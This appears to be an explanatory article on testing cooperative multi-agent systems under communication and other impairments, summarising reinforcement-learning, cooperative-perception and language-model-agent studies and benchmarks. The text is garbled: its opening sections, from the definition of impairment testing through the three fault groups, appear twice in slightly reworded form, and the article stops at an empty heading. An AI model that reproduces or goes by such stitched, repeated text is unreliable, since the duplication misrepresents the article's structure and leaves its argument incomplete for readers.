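# Reporting the robustness of cooperative AI: why papers should test several impairment conditions

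## What does it mean to test a cooperative system under impairment?

In AI research, a cooperative system is a group of agents that pursue a shared goal and usually exchange information to reach it. The agents might be delivery robots, cars that pool their sensor readings, units in a strategy game, or language-model agents that split up a programming job. Each agent typically sees only part of the situation, and messages from teammates fill in some of the rest. To test such a system under impairment, researchers deliberately disturb it by a known amount and measure how much worse it performs. They often delete messages, delay them, or change their contents. They can also disturb the sensors, the agents' actions, or the environment.

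Most research skips this step. *Robust and Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed methods for training teams that communicate and found that most assume instant, reliable messages and unlimited bandwidth. Real radio links drop and delay messages. *AgentComm-Bench* (Bansal and Gangwani, 2026) puts packet loss between robots at 5–30% and delays at 50–500 milliseconds. So a score from a perfect channel doesn't show how the same team would do on an ordinary one.

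### Three kinds of team

The evidence comes from three research fields, each with its own kind of message and its own way of keeping score.

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents by trial and error, adjusting their behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward from the environment. In cooperative MARL, all agents receive the same reward. *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses teams of three to eight units in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles from the video game StarCraft II. Each unit sees only what is within its sight range. At every time step, it broadcasts a compressed numerical summary of its own situation, along with the action it just took, and its teammates' networks use both to choose their next moves. The score is the share of battles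 won over 1,000 test episodes, each a complete run of the task.

In cooperative perception, vehicles and roadside units share sensor data so that a car can detect objects its own sensors can't see. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) distinguishes early fusion, which shares raw data such as laser-scanner point clouds, from intermediate fusion, which shares features (numerical maps that a neural network computes from the raw data), and late fusion, which shares only the finished list of detected objects. The usual score is average precision, which is higher when a system finds more of the real objects and reports fewer false ones. A detection counts only if the predicted box overlaps the true box by enough; Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse2comm*, report results at overlap thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7. These tests don't involve any driving, so the score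 doesn't measure what the car would do after detecting an object.

Teams of language-model agents mostly write to each other in ordinary language. In one of the workflows in *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a Planner sends instructions to a Worker, the Worker uses tools and passes its evidence to a Verifier, and a final agent makes the decision. The score is task success on jobs such as navigating a shopping site or fixing code in a repository. For some workflows, Zhou and colleagues also require that the expected evidence arrived and supports the answer, so a team can give the right answer and still fail.

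A 58% win rate and an average precision of 58 have nothing to do with each other, so comparing raw scores across these fields is hopeless. What does carry across is comparing a team with itself. One useful reference point is the no-communication baseline, the score of the same agents when they exchange no messages. In a StarCraft battle called corridor, Hu and colleagues measured a win rate of 57.9% with perfect messages and 6.1% with none. In another, 3s_vs_3z, the figures were 93.0% and 70.9%, because there each unit can more or less win on its own. The first team has far more to lose from a bad channel. (These baselines come from agents that trained with messages and then lost them. A team that had trained without messages from the start might well do better.)

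### Putting the fault between sender and receiver

An impairment is a controlled disturbance, and its severity is its strength on a stated scale, such as the percentage of messages lost. Each impairment at a given severity is a separate condition, so 20% and 50% message loss are two conditions. The clean condition is the test with no impairment.

Injecting an impairment into the messages takes a small piece of test code, an interceptor, that sits between the agents:

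1. The sender produces its message exactly as it would in a clean run.
2. The interceptor catches the message before the receiver reads it.
3. The interceptor applies the impairment. For 20% loss, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and deletes the message if the number is below 0.2. For a five-step delay, it holds the message in a queue for five steps. For wrong data, it overwrites part of the content.
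4. The receiver gets whatever is left, possibly nothing, and acts on it.
5. At the end of the episode the experimenter records the usual score, then repeats the whole thing over many episodes and severities.

The agents stay the same throughout. Hu and colleagues model message loss as a switch on each link from one agent to another. The switch is 1 if the message arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and it is 0 with probability *p*, independently at every step. Once a link goes silent, the silence lasts 1/(1 − *p*) steps on average, which is 2 steps at 50% loss, 5 at 80% and 10 at 90%. Going from 80% to 90% loss therefore doubles the average gap.

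For cooperative perception, the same method works on stored sensor data. Yang and colleagues simulate packet loss by blanking out a random share of the transmitted features, from none to 90%. They simulate delay by giving the receiver features from 200 milliseconds earlier. They also add random noise to the partner vehicle's position and orientation, on the order of half a metre and three degrees, to imitate small errors in its estimate of where it is.

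The difference between two scores is meaningful only if the test is carefully controlled. Zhou and colleagues also send their clean runs through the interceptor, which passes every message on unchanged, so that the test code itself can't cause the difference. They also check that each fault really happened. In their main experiment, 318 of the 16,200 runs scheduled to have a fault never delivered it, and they excluded those runs when measuring the fault's effects. Hu and colleagues fix the random seeds within each episode, so that competing methods face the same random draws. The location of the fault also matters. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can delay either a message between two agents or an agent's call to its language model. A teammate may wait just as long in both cases, but only the message delay is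 a communication fault.

### Delivery, timing and content

Communication impairments fall roughly into three groups. Delivery faults affect whether and when a message arrives. They include loss, delay, and low bandwidth, which forces the sender to shrink or drop messages. Timing faults cause agents to use information from different moments, either because their clocks disagree or because an agent's stored information about its teammates is out of date. Content faults put wrong data in messages that otherwise look normal.

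The line between timing faults and content corruption is blurry. A car moving at 50 km/h covers about 2.8 metres in 200 milliseconds, so a report of its position that was accurate when sent is wrong if it arrives that late. Bansal and Gangwani classify stale memory both ways, as a timing fault in their appendix and as content corruption in their main text. Both labels seem fair to me, since one describes the cause and the other the effect.

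## What does it mean to test a cooperative system under impairment?

In AI research, a cooperative system is a group of agents that pursue a shared goal and usually exchange information. The agents might be delivery robots, cars that pool their sensor readings, units in a strategy game, or language-model agents splitting up a programming job. Each agent typically sees only part of the situation, and messages from teammates fill in some of the rest. To test such a system under impairment, researchers disturb it on purpose and by a known amount, then measure how much worse it performs. They often delete, delay or alter messages, but they can also disturb the sensors, the agents' actions or the environment.

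Most research doesn't test systems under impairment. In *Robust and Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed methods for training teams that communicate and found that most of them assume instant, reliable messages and unlimited bandwidth. Real radio links lose and delay messages. In *AgentComm-Bench*, Bansal and Gangwani (2026) put packet loss between robots at 5–30% and delays at 50–500 milliseconds. A team's score on a perfect channel therefore doesn't show how well it would do on an ordinary one.

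### Three kinds of team

The evidence comes from three research fields, each with its own kind of message and its own way of keeping score.

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents by trial and error. The agents act, the environment returns a number called the reward, and training adjusts the agents' behaviour to earn more of it. In the cooperative version, all agents receive the same reward. In *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction*, Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026) work with teams of three to eight units in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles from the video game StarCraft II. Each unit perceives only what is within its sight range. At every time step, it broadcasts the action it just took and a compressed numerical summary of its situation, and its teammates' networks use both to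 choose their next moves. The score is the share of battles won over 1,000 test episodes, each of which is one complete run of the task.

In cooperative perception, vehicles and roadside units share sensor data so that a car can detect objects its own sensors can't see. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) distinguishes early fusion, which shares raw data such as laser-scanner point clouds; intermediate fusion, which shares features, the numerical maps that a neural network computes from the raw data; and late fusion, which shares only the finished list of detected objects. The usual score is average precision, which rewards a system for finding real objects and penalises it for reporting objects that aren't there. A detection counts only if the predicted box overlaps the true box by enough; *Sparse2comm* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results at overlap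 thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7. These tests involve no driving, and the score measures only what the car detects, not what it would do next.

Teams of language-model agents mostly write to each other in ordinary language. In one workflow from *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a Planner sends instructions to a Worker, the Worker uses tools and passes its evidence to a Verifier, and a final agent makes the decision. The score is task success, on jobs such as navigating a shopping site or fixing code in a repository. For some workflows, Zhou and colleagues also require that the expected evidence arrived and supports the answer, so a team can give the right answer and still fail.

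A 58% win rate and an average precision of 58 have nothing to do with each other, so comparing raw scores across these fields is hopeless. What does carry across is comparing a team with itself. One useful reference point is the no-communication baseline, the score of the same agents when they exchange no messages. In a StarCraft battle called corridor, Hu and colleagues measured a win rate of 57.9% with perfect messages and 6.1% with none. In another, 3s_vs_3z, the figures were 93.0% and 70.9%, because there each unit can more or less win on its own. The corridor team has far more to lose from a bad channel. (These baselines come from agents that trained with messages and then lost them. A team that had trained without messages from the start might well do better.)

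### Putting the fault between sender and receiver

An impairment is a controlled disturbance, and its severity is its strength on a stated scale, such as the percentage of messages lost. One impairment at one severity makes a condition, so "20% message loss" and "50% message loss" are two conditions. The clean condition has no impairment.

Injecting an impairment into the messages takes a small piece of test code, an interceptor, that sits between the agents:

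1. The sender produces its message exactly as it would in a clean run.
2. The interceptor catches the message before the receiver reads it.
3. The interceptor applies the impairment. For 20% loss, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and deletes the message if the number is below 0.2. For a five-step delay, it holds the message in a queue for five steps. For wrong data, it overwrites part of the content.
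4. The receiver gets whatever is left, possibly nothing, and acts on it.
5. At the end of the episode the experimenter records the usual score, then repeats the whole thing over many episodes and severities.

The agents stay the same throughout. Hu and colleagues model message loss as a switch on each link from one agent to another. The switch is 1 if the message arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and it is 0 with probability *p*, independently at every step. Under this model, once a link drops a message, the gap lasts 1/(1 − *p*) steps on average. That is 2 steps at 50% loss, 5 at 80% and 10 at 90%, so going from 80% to 90% loss doubles the average gap.

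The same method works for cooperative perception, using stored sensor data. Yang and colleagues simulate packet loss by blanking out a random share of the transmitted features, from none to 90%. They simulate delay by giving the receiver features from 200 milliseconds earlier. They also add random noise to the partner's position and orientation, roughly half a metre and three degrees, to imitate small errors in how the partner vehicle locates itself.

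To interpret the difference between two scores, researchers need to rule out other causes. Zhou and colleagues send their clean runs through the same instrumented path, which passes every message on unchanged, so the test code can't cause the difference. They also check that each fault really happened. In their main experiment, 318 of the 16,200 runs scheduled to have a fault didn't have one, and they excluded those runs when measuring the fault's effects. Hu and colleagues fix the random seeds within each episode so that competing methods face the same random draws. Where the fault is introduced also matters. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can delay either a message between two agents or an agent's call to its language model. A teammate may wait just as long in both cases, but only the message delay is a communication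 fault.

### Delivery, timing and content

Communication impairments fall roughly into three groups. Delivery faults (loss, delay, and low bandwidth) affect whether and when a message arrives, and low bandwidth forces the sender to shrink or drop messages. Timing faults leave agents working with data from different moments, either because their clocks disagree or because an agent's stored information about its teammates is out of date. Content faults are wrong data in messages that otherwise look normal.

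Timing faults and content corruption overlap. A car moving at 50 km/h covers about 2.8 metres in 200 milliseconds, so an accurate report of its position is wrong by the time it arrives if it is delayed that long. Bansal and Gangwani list stale memory as a timing fault in their appendix but as content corruption in their main text. Both labels are defensible, since the first describes the cause and the second describes what the receiver ends up with.

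The most important difference for the receiver is probably whether it can detect the fault. An agent that expects a message at every step can tell when one is missing and fall back on its own observations, but a well-formed message containing a false position gives it no sign that anything is wrong. On ordinary digital links, radio noise normally causes lost messages rather than wrong content, because each packet includes an error-detecting code and the receiving hardware discards any packet that fails the check. In Hu and colleagues' channel model, the agent likewise receives either the intact message or nothing. Wrong content mostly comes from other sources, such as a faulty sensor or an attacker.

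What an experimenter does to the network can also differ from what the agents experience. When Zhou and colleagues added a fixed delay at a low level of the network, it caused a late message in 58.3% of runs and a timeout in the other 41.7%. A paper that reports only the added delay therefore describes the test incompletely.

Many impairments don't affect the messages between agents. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used 13 disturbances, of which six affected the agents' observations, six affected their actions and one changed the environment, such as the mass of an object. They applied the observation and action disturbances either mildly to every agent or more strongly to a single one. In cooperative perception, Du, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *RCP-Bench*, tested ten models under 14 kinds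 of camera corruption, with causes including bad weather and failing sensors. Under such corruption, messages that arrive intact may still spread one car's bad view to the others.

### Robustness and resilience

People often use these two words interchangeably, and for testing purposes that's a mistake. Robustness is how well a system performs while a disturbance is going on. Resilience is how well it recovers afterwards. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's risk framework, draws much the same line, defining robustness as keeping up performance in varied circumstances and resilience as returning to normal function after an unexpected adverse event. (It muddies the water a little by also calling a system resilient if it can withstand such events, which is close to robustness again.)

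Li and colleagues measure robustness and resilience separately. Both measures use the total reward of an episode, *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …, where *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. To measure robustness, they start from ordinary states, keep the disturbance on, and average the total over disturbances. To measure resilience, they let the disturbance push the team into a bad state, switch the disturbance off, start a new episode from that state, and average the total reward.

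Their motivating example is a city's power grid. The grid needs robustness to keep running through sensor noise and small swings in demand. After an earthquake blacks out half the city, the priority is restoring power quickly. A system can have one property without the other. Li and colleagues describe policies that recover well from unusual starting positions but fail under constant noise, because small errors keep leading them to choose the wrong actions. Other policies cope with constant noise but cannot recover from a state they rarely encountered in training. A test that applies 30% packet loss throughout an episode measures only robustness, so a good result is weak evidence that the team would regroup after a ten-second communication blackout.

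### AgentComm-Bench

The benchmark that Bansal and Gangwani released in March 2026 is about as simple as such a test can be. Four agents do one of three tasks on a 20 × 20 grid.

In the navigation task, a coordinator gives each agent three waypoints in sequence, and the team has 50 steps to reach them. The coordinator sends each waypoint as a list of 400 numbers, one for each grid cell, with a 1 at the waypoint and 0 everywhere else. The agent finds the largest number and walks to that cell. In the search task, the grid contains 20 hidden targets, and the coordinator assigns each agent a sequence of four zones, but an agent finds a target only by standing on its exact cell. In the perception task, each agent observes its own quadrant, and the team merges the four detection grids by taking the highest value for each cell.

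The benchmark has six impairments, each with 11 evenly spaced severity levels that start at zero:

| Impairment | Group | What the test does | Highest severity | Step between levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | Delivery | Delays messages by a fixed time | 500 ms | 50 ms |
| Packet loss | Delivery | Deletes each message with a set probability | 80% | 8 points |
| Bandwidth collapse | Delivery | Cuts the capacity of the channel | 100% | 10 points |
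| Asynchronous updates | Timing | Offsets each agent's state by a random number of steps | 10 steps | 1 step |
| Stale memory | Timing | Stops refreshing what agents remember of each other | 20 steps | 2 steps |
| Conflicting evidence | Content | Corrupts a share of each agent's observations | 40% | 4 points |

The severity of these impairments depends on the length of the task. Twenty steps of stale memory cover 40% of a navigation episode and all of a perception episode, which lasts 20 steps.

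Bansal and Gangwani compare five communication methods. No-Comm sends nothing and is the baseline. Full-Comm sends the whole message at full precision. Compressed-Comm rounds each number to 4 bits. Event-Triggered sends a message only when it contains enough signal. ResilientComm, their own proposal, sends two copies of everything and gives older information less weight. If the channel loses 80% of messages independently, sending two copies reduces the effective loss to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. In the navigation and search tasks, Full-Comm, Compressed-Comm and Event-Triggered behave almost identically, because the single 1 in each message survives the rounding and always clears the trigger threshold, so the comparison in those tasks is effectively between sending no message, one copy and two copies.

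With 30 episodes per condition, the full set has 5 × 3 × 6 × 11 × 30 = 29,700 runs, which take about three and a half minutes on one processor core. The simulation is small and uses hand-written methods that don't learn. It can't be used to estimate how much worse a real fleet of cars would perform under impairment. Bansal and Gangwani use it mainly to support their proposal that papers report results under at least three impairments. It is useful as a worked example because anyone can check the numbers by hand.

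In the clean navigation runs, teams that communicate reach 96.7% of their waypoints, or 348 of 360 (four agents with three waypoints each, over 30 episodes). Teams without messages reach 3.6%, or 13 waypoints, because the agents don't know where to go and wander at random. In the clean search runs, communicating teams find 26.8% of the targets (161 of 600) and silent teams find 20.7% (124), a difference of a little over one target per episode. If an agent moves one cell per step, four agents can cover only about half the grid in 50 steps even when they never cross paths, which would help explain why both search scores are low.

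Perception is the one task where messages don't help. Its F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of objects found, is 95.8 with or without them, because each agent already detects the objects in its own quadrant reliably. Messages can only lower this score or leave it unchanged, so the task can't show that communication helps, but it is quite good for testing whether communication hurts.

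## Does good performance in one condition carry over to others?

Unlike the hand-written agents in AgentComm-Bench, a trained agent acts on a policy, usually a neural network that turns what the agent perceives into an action. Nobody can inspect a finished network and predict how it will react to a disturbance it never met in training, so researchers have to test it. Since there are many possible disturbances, it would be convenient if one score could predict the rest. For trained policies, one score predicts others fairly well under mild disturbance and badly under severe disturbance. This applies both to using clean scores to predict which team will do best under bad conditions and to using a team's performance with noisy sensors to predict how it will cope with faulty motors.

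### Early tests on a handful of teams

*On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes itself as the first robustness analysis of cooperative reinforcement-learning teams. Its main result was that an attacker could control the whole team's reward by interfering with one agent.

When Guo, Chen and colleagues wrote *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), existing attacks each targeted one thing, such as the agents' observations. A team that withstands one attack may still fail under another, so they built MARLSafe, a test suite that combined several. They trained StarCraft teams with two popular algorithms, QMIX and MAPPO. QMIX is value-based: each agent learns to estimate how much future reward each action will bring, and takes the action with the highest estimate. MAPPO is a policy-gradient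 method, which adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly.

In the observation test, they nudged the numbers each agent perceives by up to 0.05, in whichever direction made its preferred action look worse. In the action test, they took over one agent and trained it to make its own team lose. These are the wins out of 32 battles:

| Battle | Algorithm | Clean | Disturbed observations | One traitor |
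|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z (five units a side) | QMIX | 31 | 3 | 0 |
| 2s3z | MAPPO | 32 | 21 | 0 |
| 11m (eleven units a side) | QMIX | 32 | 0 | 2 |
| 11m | MAPPO | 32 | 10 | 0 |

Without impairments, MAPPO and QMIX have indistinguishable scores. With disturbed observations on 2s3z, MAPPO wins seven times as often as QMIX, and with a traitor in the team both lose almost every battle. Ten trained units normally beat eleven computer-controlled ones almost every time, so losing one fighter doesn't explain these defeats. With a traitor on 11m, QMIX won two of 32 battles and MAPPO won none. That difference could easily be due to chance, though Guo and colleagues took it as a sign that QMIX handles the traitor better.

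Their third test flipped the sign of the largest 10% of rewards during training, and all four teams then won nothing. Corrupting the training produces a different team instead of impairing a finished one, so this result is little help in judging whether a finished team's score carries over to other conditions.

A year earlier, *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition* (Phan, Belzner and colleagues, 2021) tested teams in which some members had been replaced. Cooperative strangers replaced half of the team, or agents trained to obstruct replaced a quarter, half or three quarters of it. The tests used two sizes of a hunting game and two sizes of a simulated factory. With cooperative strangers, standard algorithms did best in three of these four settings. In the worst case, RADAR, a method that Phan and colleagues had designed for this purpose, did best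 in three of the four. The best method clearly differed between cooperative strangers and the worst case in two settings, the larger hunt and the smaller factory. However, the obstructive agents came from variants of RADAR, which may have given it an advantage.

### A much larger study

These tests covered a few algorithms on a few small tasks. Li and colleagues, two of whom had worked on MARLSafe, studied the same question on a much larger scale in a paper on robustness and resilience, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025.

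Li and colleagues used 18 tasks in four simulated environments. In six tasks, a pair of robot hands push blocks, swing cups or throw objects to each other. In another six, small drones fly in formation. In three traffic tasks, agents control either the signals on a grid of streets or the vehicles in a convoy. In the last three, between 6 and 38 solar-power inverters have to keep the voltage of a power grid within limits. Two of the simulators are modelled on physical robots and two are built from real traffic and power-grid data, and Li and colleagues call all four "real-world" environments.

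They trained teams with MAPPO, its relative HAPPO, and MADDPG. All three algorithms train an actor network, which picks the actions, and a critic network, which estimates future reward and is used only during training. Starting from a common default, they then changed one training setting at a time, such as the size of the network or the learning rate (how much each update changes the network), to produce 34 model variants.

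The study ran 82,620 experiments (5 random seeds × 27 test settings × 18 tasks × 34 variants). The 27 settings are one clean test, 13 tests of robustness and 13 of resilience. Each "experiment" is therefore one evaluation, and the same arithmetic gives 3,060 trained teams (5 × 18 × 34). That is still very large for this field, and the study took about 230,000 hours on a high-end graphics card.

There are three types of observation and action disturbance. The mildest is random noise. A greedy attack picks the most damaging change at each step without looking ahead. A learned attack uses a second policy that Li and colleagues trained to do as much harm as possible over the whole episode. The strength is 0.1 when the disturbance affects all agents and 0.2 when it affects only one. For actions, the strength *ε* is the weight of the attacker's policy in the mixture *ε* × attacker + (1 − *ε*) ×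 agent, so at 0.1 the attacker chooses roughly one action in ten.

For the environment disturbance, Li and colleagues drew 50 random versions of each environment, varying things like obstacle size or vehicles' top speed, and kept the worst result.

None of the study's 13 disturbances is applied to the messages, so its findings about sensors and actions extend to lost or late messages only by analogy.

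### Clean scores predict less as the damage grows

Li and colleagues put all tasks on a common scale and then computed, for each disturbance, the Pearson correlation between the clean reward and the reward under that disturbance. A correlation of 1 means that the two rewards, plotted against each other, fall on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

Clean scores were a good guide to impaired scores when a disturbance reduced performance only a little, but a poor guide when it reduced performance a lot. The correlations between the two scores were high for disturbed observations, and for environment changes they exceeded 0.88 for robustness and 0.95 for resilience. But when Li and colleagues plotted the correlations against the performance loss each disturbance caused, they found that the correlations fell as the loss grew.

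The two figures they report for this, *r* = 0.85 for robustness and *r* = 0.76 for resilience, are easy to misread. Neither is the correlation between clean and impaired scores. Every point on the plot is already a correlation of that kind, and the two figures measure how closely those points follow a straight line as severity changes. Squaring them gives the share of the variation that severity accounts for, about 72% for robustness and 58% for resilience. Someone who quotes the study as finding that "clean performance and robustness correlate at 0.85" has it nearly backwards. (The positive sign presumably means that they counted a loss as a negative change, so that milder disturbances sit further to the right.)

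Some weakening of this kind is close to inevitable. Suppose that a team's impaired score is its clean score minus a loss, and that the size of the loss has nothing to do with the clean score. Write *s* for the standard deviation of the clean scores across teams and *t* for the standard deviation of the losses. The correlation between clean and impaired scores is then

*s* / √(*s*² + *t*²).

The correlation is 0.89 if the losses vary half as much as the clean scores, 0.71 if they vary equally, and 0.32 if the losses vary three times as much. A mild disturbance lowers every team's score a little, so *t* is small. A severe one may ruin one team's score and barely affect another's, which makes *t* larger. When it ruins every team's score, as the traitor did in MARLSafe, there is no variation left for the clean scores to predict.

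In the formula, the correlation depends on *s*, the spread of clean scores among the teams being compared. The study's 34 variants include learning rates ten times higher and ten times lower than the default, and some of those teams probably trained badly. A team that can't fly its drones in still air won't manage it with noisy sensors either, and such failures raise the correlation. Papers usually compare methods that all work, so their clean scores are close together near the top. In those comparisons, the clean score will predict even less than the correlations in Li and colleagues suggest.

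Li and colleagues also noticed that, within a single training run, robustness and resilience keep changing after the clean reward has levelled off. They compared saving the final network, as is usual, with saving whichever earlier network had the best combined score for clean performance, robustness and resilience. On average, the second rule raised the clean score by 2.85% and robustness by 13.62%. The comparison favours this rule because it selects networks by their results on the same tests used for the evaluation, so it was very likely to score better. Even so, the results show that a single run produces networks with nearly the same clean score but noticeably different robustness.

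The linear trend doesn't hold in every condition. For action disturbances it nearly disappears (*r* = 0.37, not statistically significant) because one algorithm, MADDPG, holds up unusually well when something interferes with a single agent's actions. Without MADDPG, *r* rises to 0.69. For environment changes, *r* is 0.99 for robustness but still not significant, which can only happen with very few data points, probably one for each algorithm.

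### Robust against what?

MADDPG is also the best example of robustness that doesn't carry over. Li and colleagues found no significant overall difference in robustness between MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, but MADDPG did better when something interfered with actions, and the other two did better when something interfered with observations. An average over all 13 disturbances would hide this difference.

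Li and colleagues' explanation for the action result is plausible. MADDPG explores by adding random noise to its actions throughout training, so its agents always train with actions that differ slightly from the ones intended. MAPPO and HAPPO start out fairly random and become more deterministic as they improve. Their explanation for the observation result is weaker. They attribute it to the centralised critic, which receives information from all agents during training, but MADDPG has a centralised critic too.

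To test the pattern across all 13 disturbances, they correlated the scores under each disturbance with the scores under every other one. They then ran an analysis of variance, which checks whether the averages of several groups differ by more than the scatter inside the groups would produce by chance. The result is an F value, and a larger F means a clearer difference. They report two comparisons:

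| Comparison | Robustness | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Observations, actions and environment | F(2, 153) = 9.53 | F(2, 153) = 14.51 |
| One agent and all agents | F(1, 142) = 4.36 | F(1, 142) = 7.00 |

The first row is significant at the 0.1% level and the second at the 5% level. Li and colleagues conclude from this that disturbances to observations, actions and the environment are "uncorrelated", as are disturbances to one agent and to all agents.

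That word is too strong, because an analysis of variance can show that some correlations are lower than others without showing that any of them is zero. Correlations averaging 0.9 within a type and 0.6 between types could produce the same F value, and a correlation of 0.6 would be useful for prediction.

Their clean-score results make a correlation of zero unlikely, at least for the milder disturbances. If two impaired scores have correlations *a* and *b* with the clean score, the correlation between them can't be lower than *ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)). For environment changes, *a* is at least 0.88. If *b* is 0.8 for an observation disturbance, which would be unremarkable under mild noise, scores under the two conditions must correlate at 0.42 or more, provided all the figures come from the same set of teams.

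Judging by the numbers in brackets after F, the first comparison used 156 correlations, but 13 disturbances form only 78 pairs. Each pair was probably counted twice, once in each direction, which would make the evidence look about twice as large as it is. Counting each pair once would roughly halve the F values. The comparison between types would still be significant, with F at about 4.7 for robustness. The comparison between one agent and all agents would drop to about 2.1 for robustness and 3.5 for resilience, both below the roughly 4.0 needed for significance at the 5% level. This is a reconstruction from the published figures, and Li and colleagues may have had another reason for the count. In any case, the test assumes independent data, and the pairs overlap because each disturbance belongs to 12 of them.

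The comparison between one agent and all agents also has a design problem. The single agent gets a disturbance of strength 0.2 and the full team gets 0.1, so a lower correlation could come from the change in scope or the change in strength. (In the appendix, the learned action attack on a single agent controls it all of the time, which would make the mismatch larger.) Li and colleagues support their reading with M3DDPG, an older method that trains agents against small disturbances to every agent and then fails when a large one hits a single agent. This is weak evidence, because Phan and colleagues found that M3DDPG came last in every setting they tried, including those with friendly teammates, so its agents may just perform poorly in general.

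The score for the environment disturbance, unlike those for the other 12, is the worst result from 50 random versions, and a minimum usually varies more than an average. Noise in a score lowers its correlation with other scores, even if the underlying abilities are closely related. Some of the varied parameters, such as the penalty for a collision between drones, change how the simulator scores the task rather than how hard it is. These are reasons to give less weight to a low correlation between the environment test and the others, but not to dismiss it, because the environment scores still track the clean scores closely.

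Finally, each variant differs from a default in only one training setting, so the correlations describe what happens when someone adjusts a known algorithm. They may not hold across several independently designed methods, which is the case that matters for most papers.

### Newer studies with different algorithms

Li and colleagues acknowledge that all their algorithms are policy-gradient methods, chosen because most of their tasks need continuous control. Value-based methods such as QMIX might behave differently. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, supply most of the missing evidence, and they compare methods that different groups designed. They took QMIX teams through nine kinds of training, most of which expose the team to one particular attack, and tested each team on a clean battle and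 under five attacks. In 3m, a battle of three against three, six of the nine did as follows:

| What the team trained against | Clean | Observation attack | Action attack | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain QMIX) | 96.0% | 76.3% | 62.5% | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| The observation attack | 94.7% | 96.3% | 45.8% | 46.9% | 1.0% |
| A learned observation attack | 97.2% | 86.3% | 45.8% | 45.6% | 0.0% |
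| The action attack | 97.1% | 72.0% | 88.5% | 41.0% | 1.0% |
| Wolfpack | 97.2% | 70.0% | 86.7% | 83.3% | 0.0% |
| Interaction-breaking | 98.6% | 87.1% | 89.0% | 70.1% | 78.3% |

Wolfpack is a coordinated action attack that targets one agent first and then the teammates that react most. The interaction-breaking attack splits the team into two groups, hides each group from the other, and pushes some agents towards actions largely unrelated to what the other group is doing.

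Two of these teams have the same clean win rate, 97.2%, but under Wolfpack one wins 83.3% of its battles and the other 45.6%. Across all nine kinds of training and all six battles in the main experiment, clean win rates range from 92.7% to 99.7%, while win rates under attack range from 0% to 98.9%. This is an extreme case of the bunching problem, and a reader who saw only the clean win rates would have no basis for choosing between the teams.

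The table is also consistent with the claim that robustness to one disturbance may not help with another. Under the action attack, the team trained against the observation attack does worse than plain QMIX (45.8% versus 62.5%). This gap is uncertain, however, because the standard deviations over five seeds are 11 and 14 points.

The other battles point to partial transfer. Averaged over all six, training against the observation attack raises the win rate over plain QMIX by 23 points under that attack, but by only 3 under the action attack. Training against the action attack adds 21 points under that attack and 10 under the observation attack, so it carries over better. It would be wrong to call the results uncorrelated here too, but a paper that tested only the observation attack would badly overrate the robustness of a team trained against it.

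The last column matters most for communication, because the interaction-breaking attack, which hides teammates from each other, is the closest these studies come to a broken link. The eight kinds of training that didn't include this attack left teams with win rates between 0% and 39.2%, even where those teams withstood everything else. Lee and colleagues designed the attack together with the training method that resists it, so the size of that method's lead deserves some suspicion. That concern applies less to the failure of the other eight. Lee and colleagues also found the weakness outside QMIX. When they repeated part of the experiment with MAPPO on three of the battles, plain MAPPO won about 98% of clean battles but only 5% to 11% under the attack.

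The effect of severity also appears in value-based methods. *SIGMA* (2026) compares several StarCraft methods under increasing observation noise. All of them do well with little or no noise, but their performance differs more as the noise grows, with QMIX losing the most. The proposed method holds up best, as in the study by Lee and colleagues.

Clean performance and robustness are only weakly correlated, but a team can become robust without giving up clean performance. The team that Lee and colleagues trained against interaction-breaking has the best average under attack in all six battles and the best clean score in five, although its clean lead never exceeds 1.4 points. When Li and colleagues chose the training settings with the best combined score for each task, clean performance rose by an average of 52.60%, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34%.

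*Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) reports that training teams to expect a shift between training and deployment doesn't necessarily lower their clean performance, and in several cases raises it. The paper contrasts this with single agents, where robust training often makes a policy too cautious. It suggests that teams differ because each agent already has to act on partial information about its surroundings and teammates, so learning to tolerate errors helps it even on a clean run.

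## Do teams of language-model agents show the same pattern?

A language model seems better equipped to handle a bad message than a trained StarCraft unit, which feeds whatever arrives into a fixed network, because it can notice that something is missing, ask again or try another tool. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) compares language-model agents with traditional ones under Byzantine faults, in which some team members send arbitrary and possibly contradictory information. The language-model teams were more reliable across various network structures.

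Greater reliability doesn't make these teams more predictable, though. As with trained policies, a team of language models that copes well with one fault may collapse under another, and the most harmful fault varies by task. These studies test a handful of systems under many faults, so they can't produce correlations across thousands of teams like those of Li and colleagues, but they record much more about what happened inside each run.

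### Pairing each faulted run with a clean one

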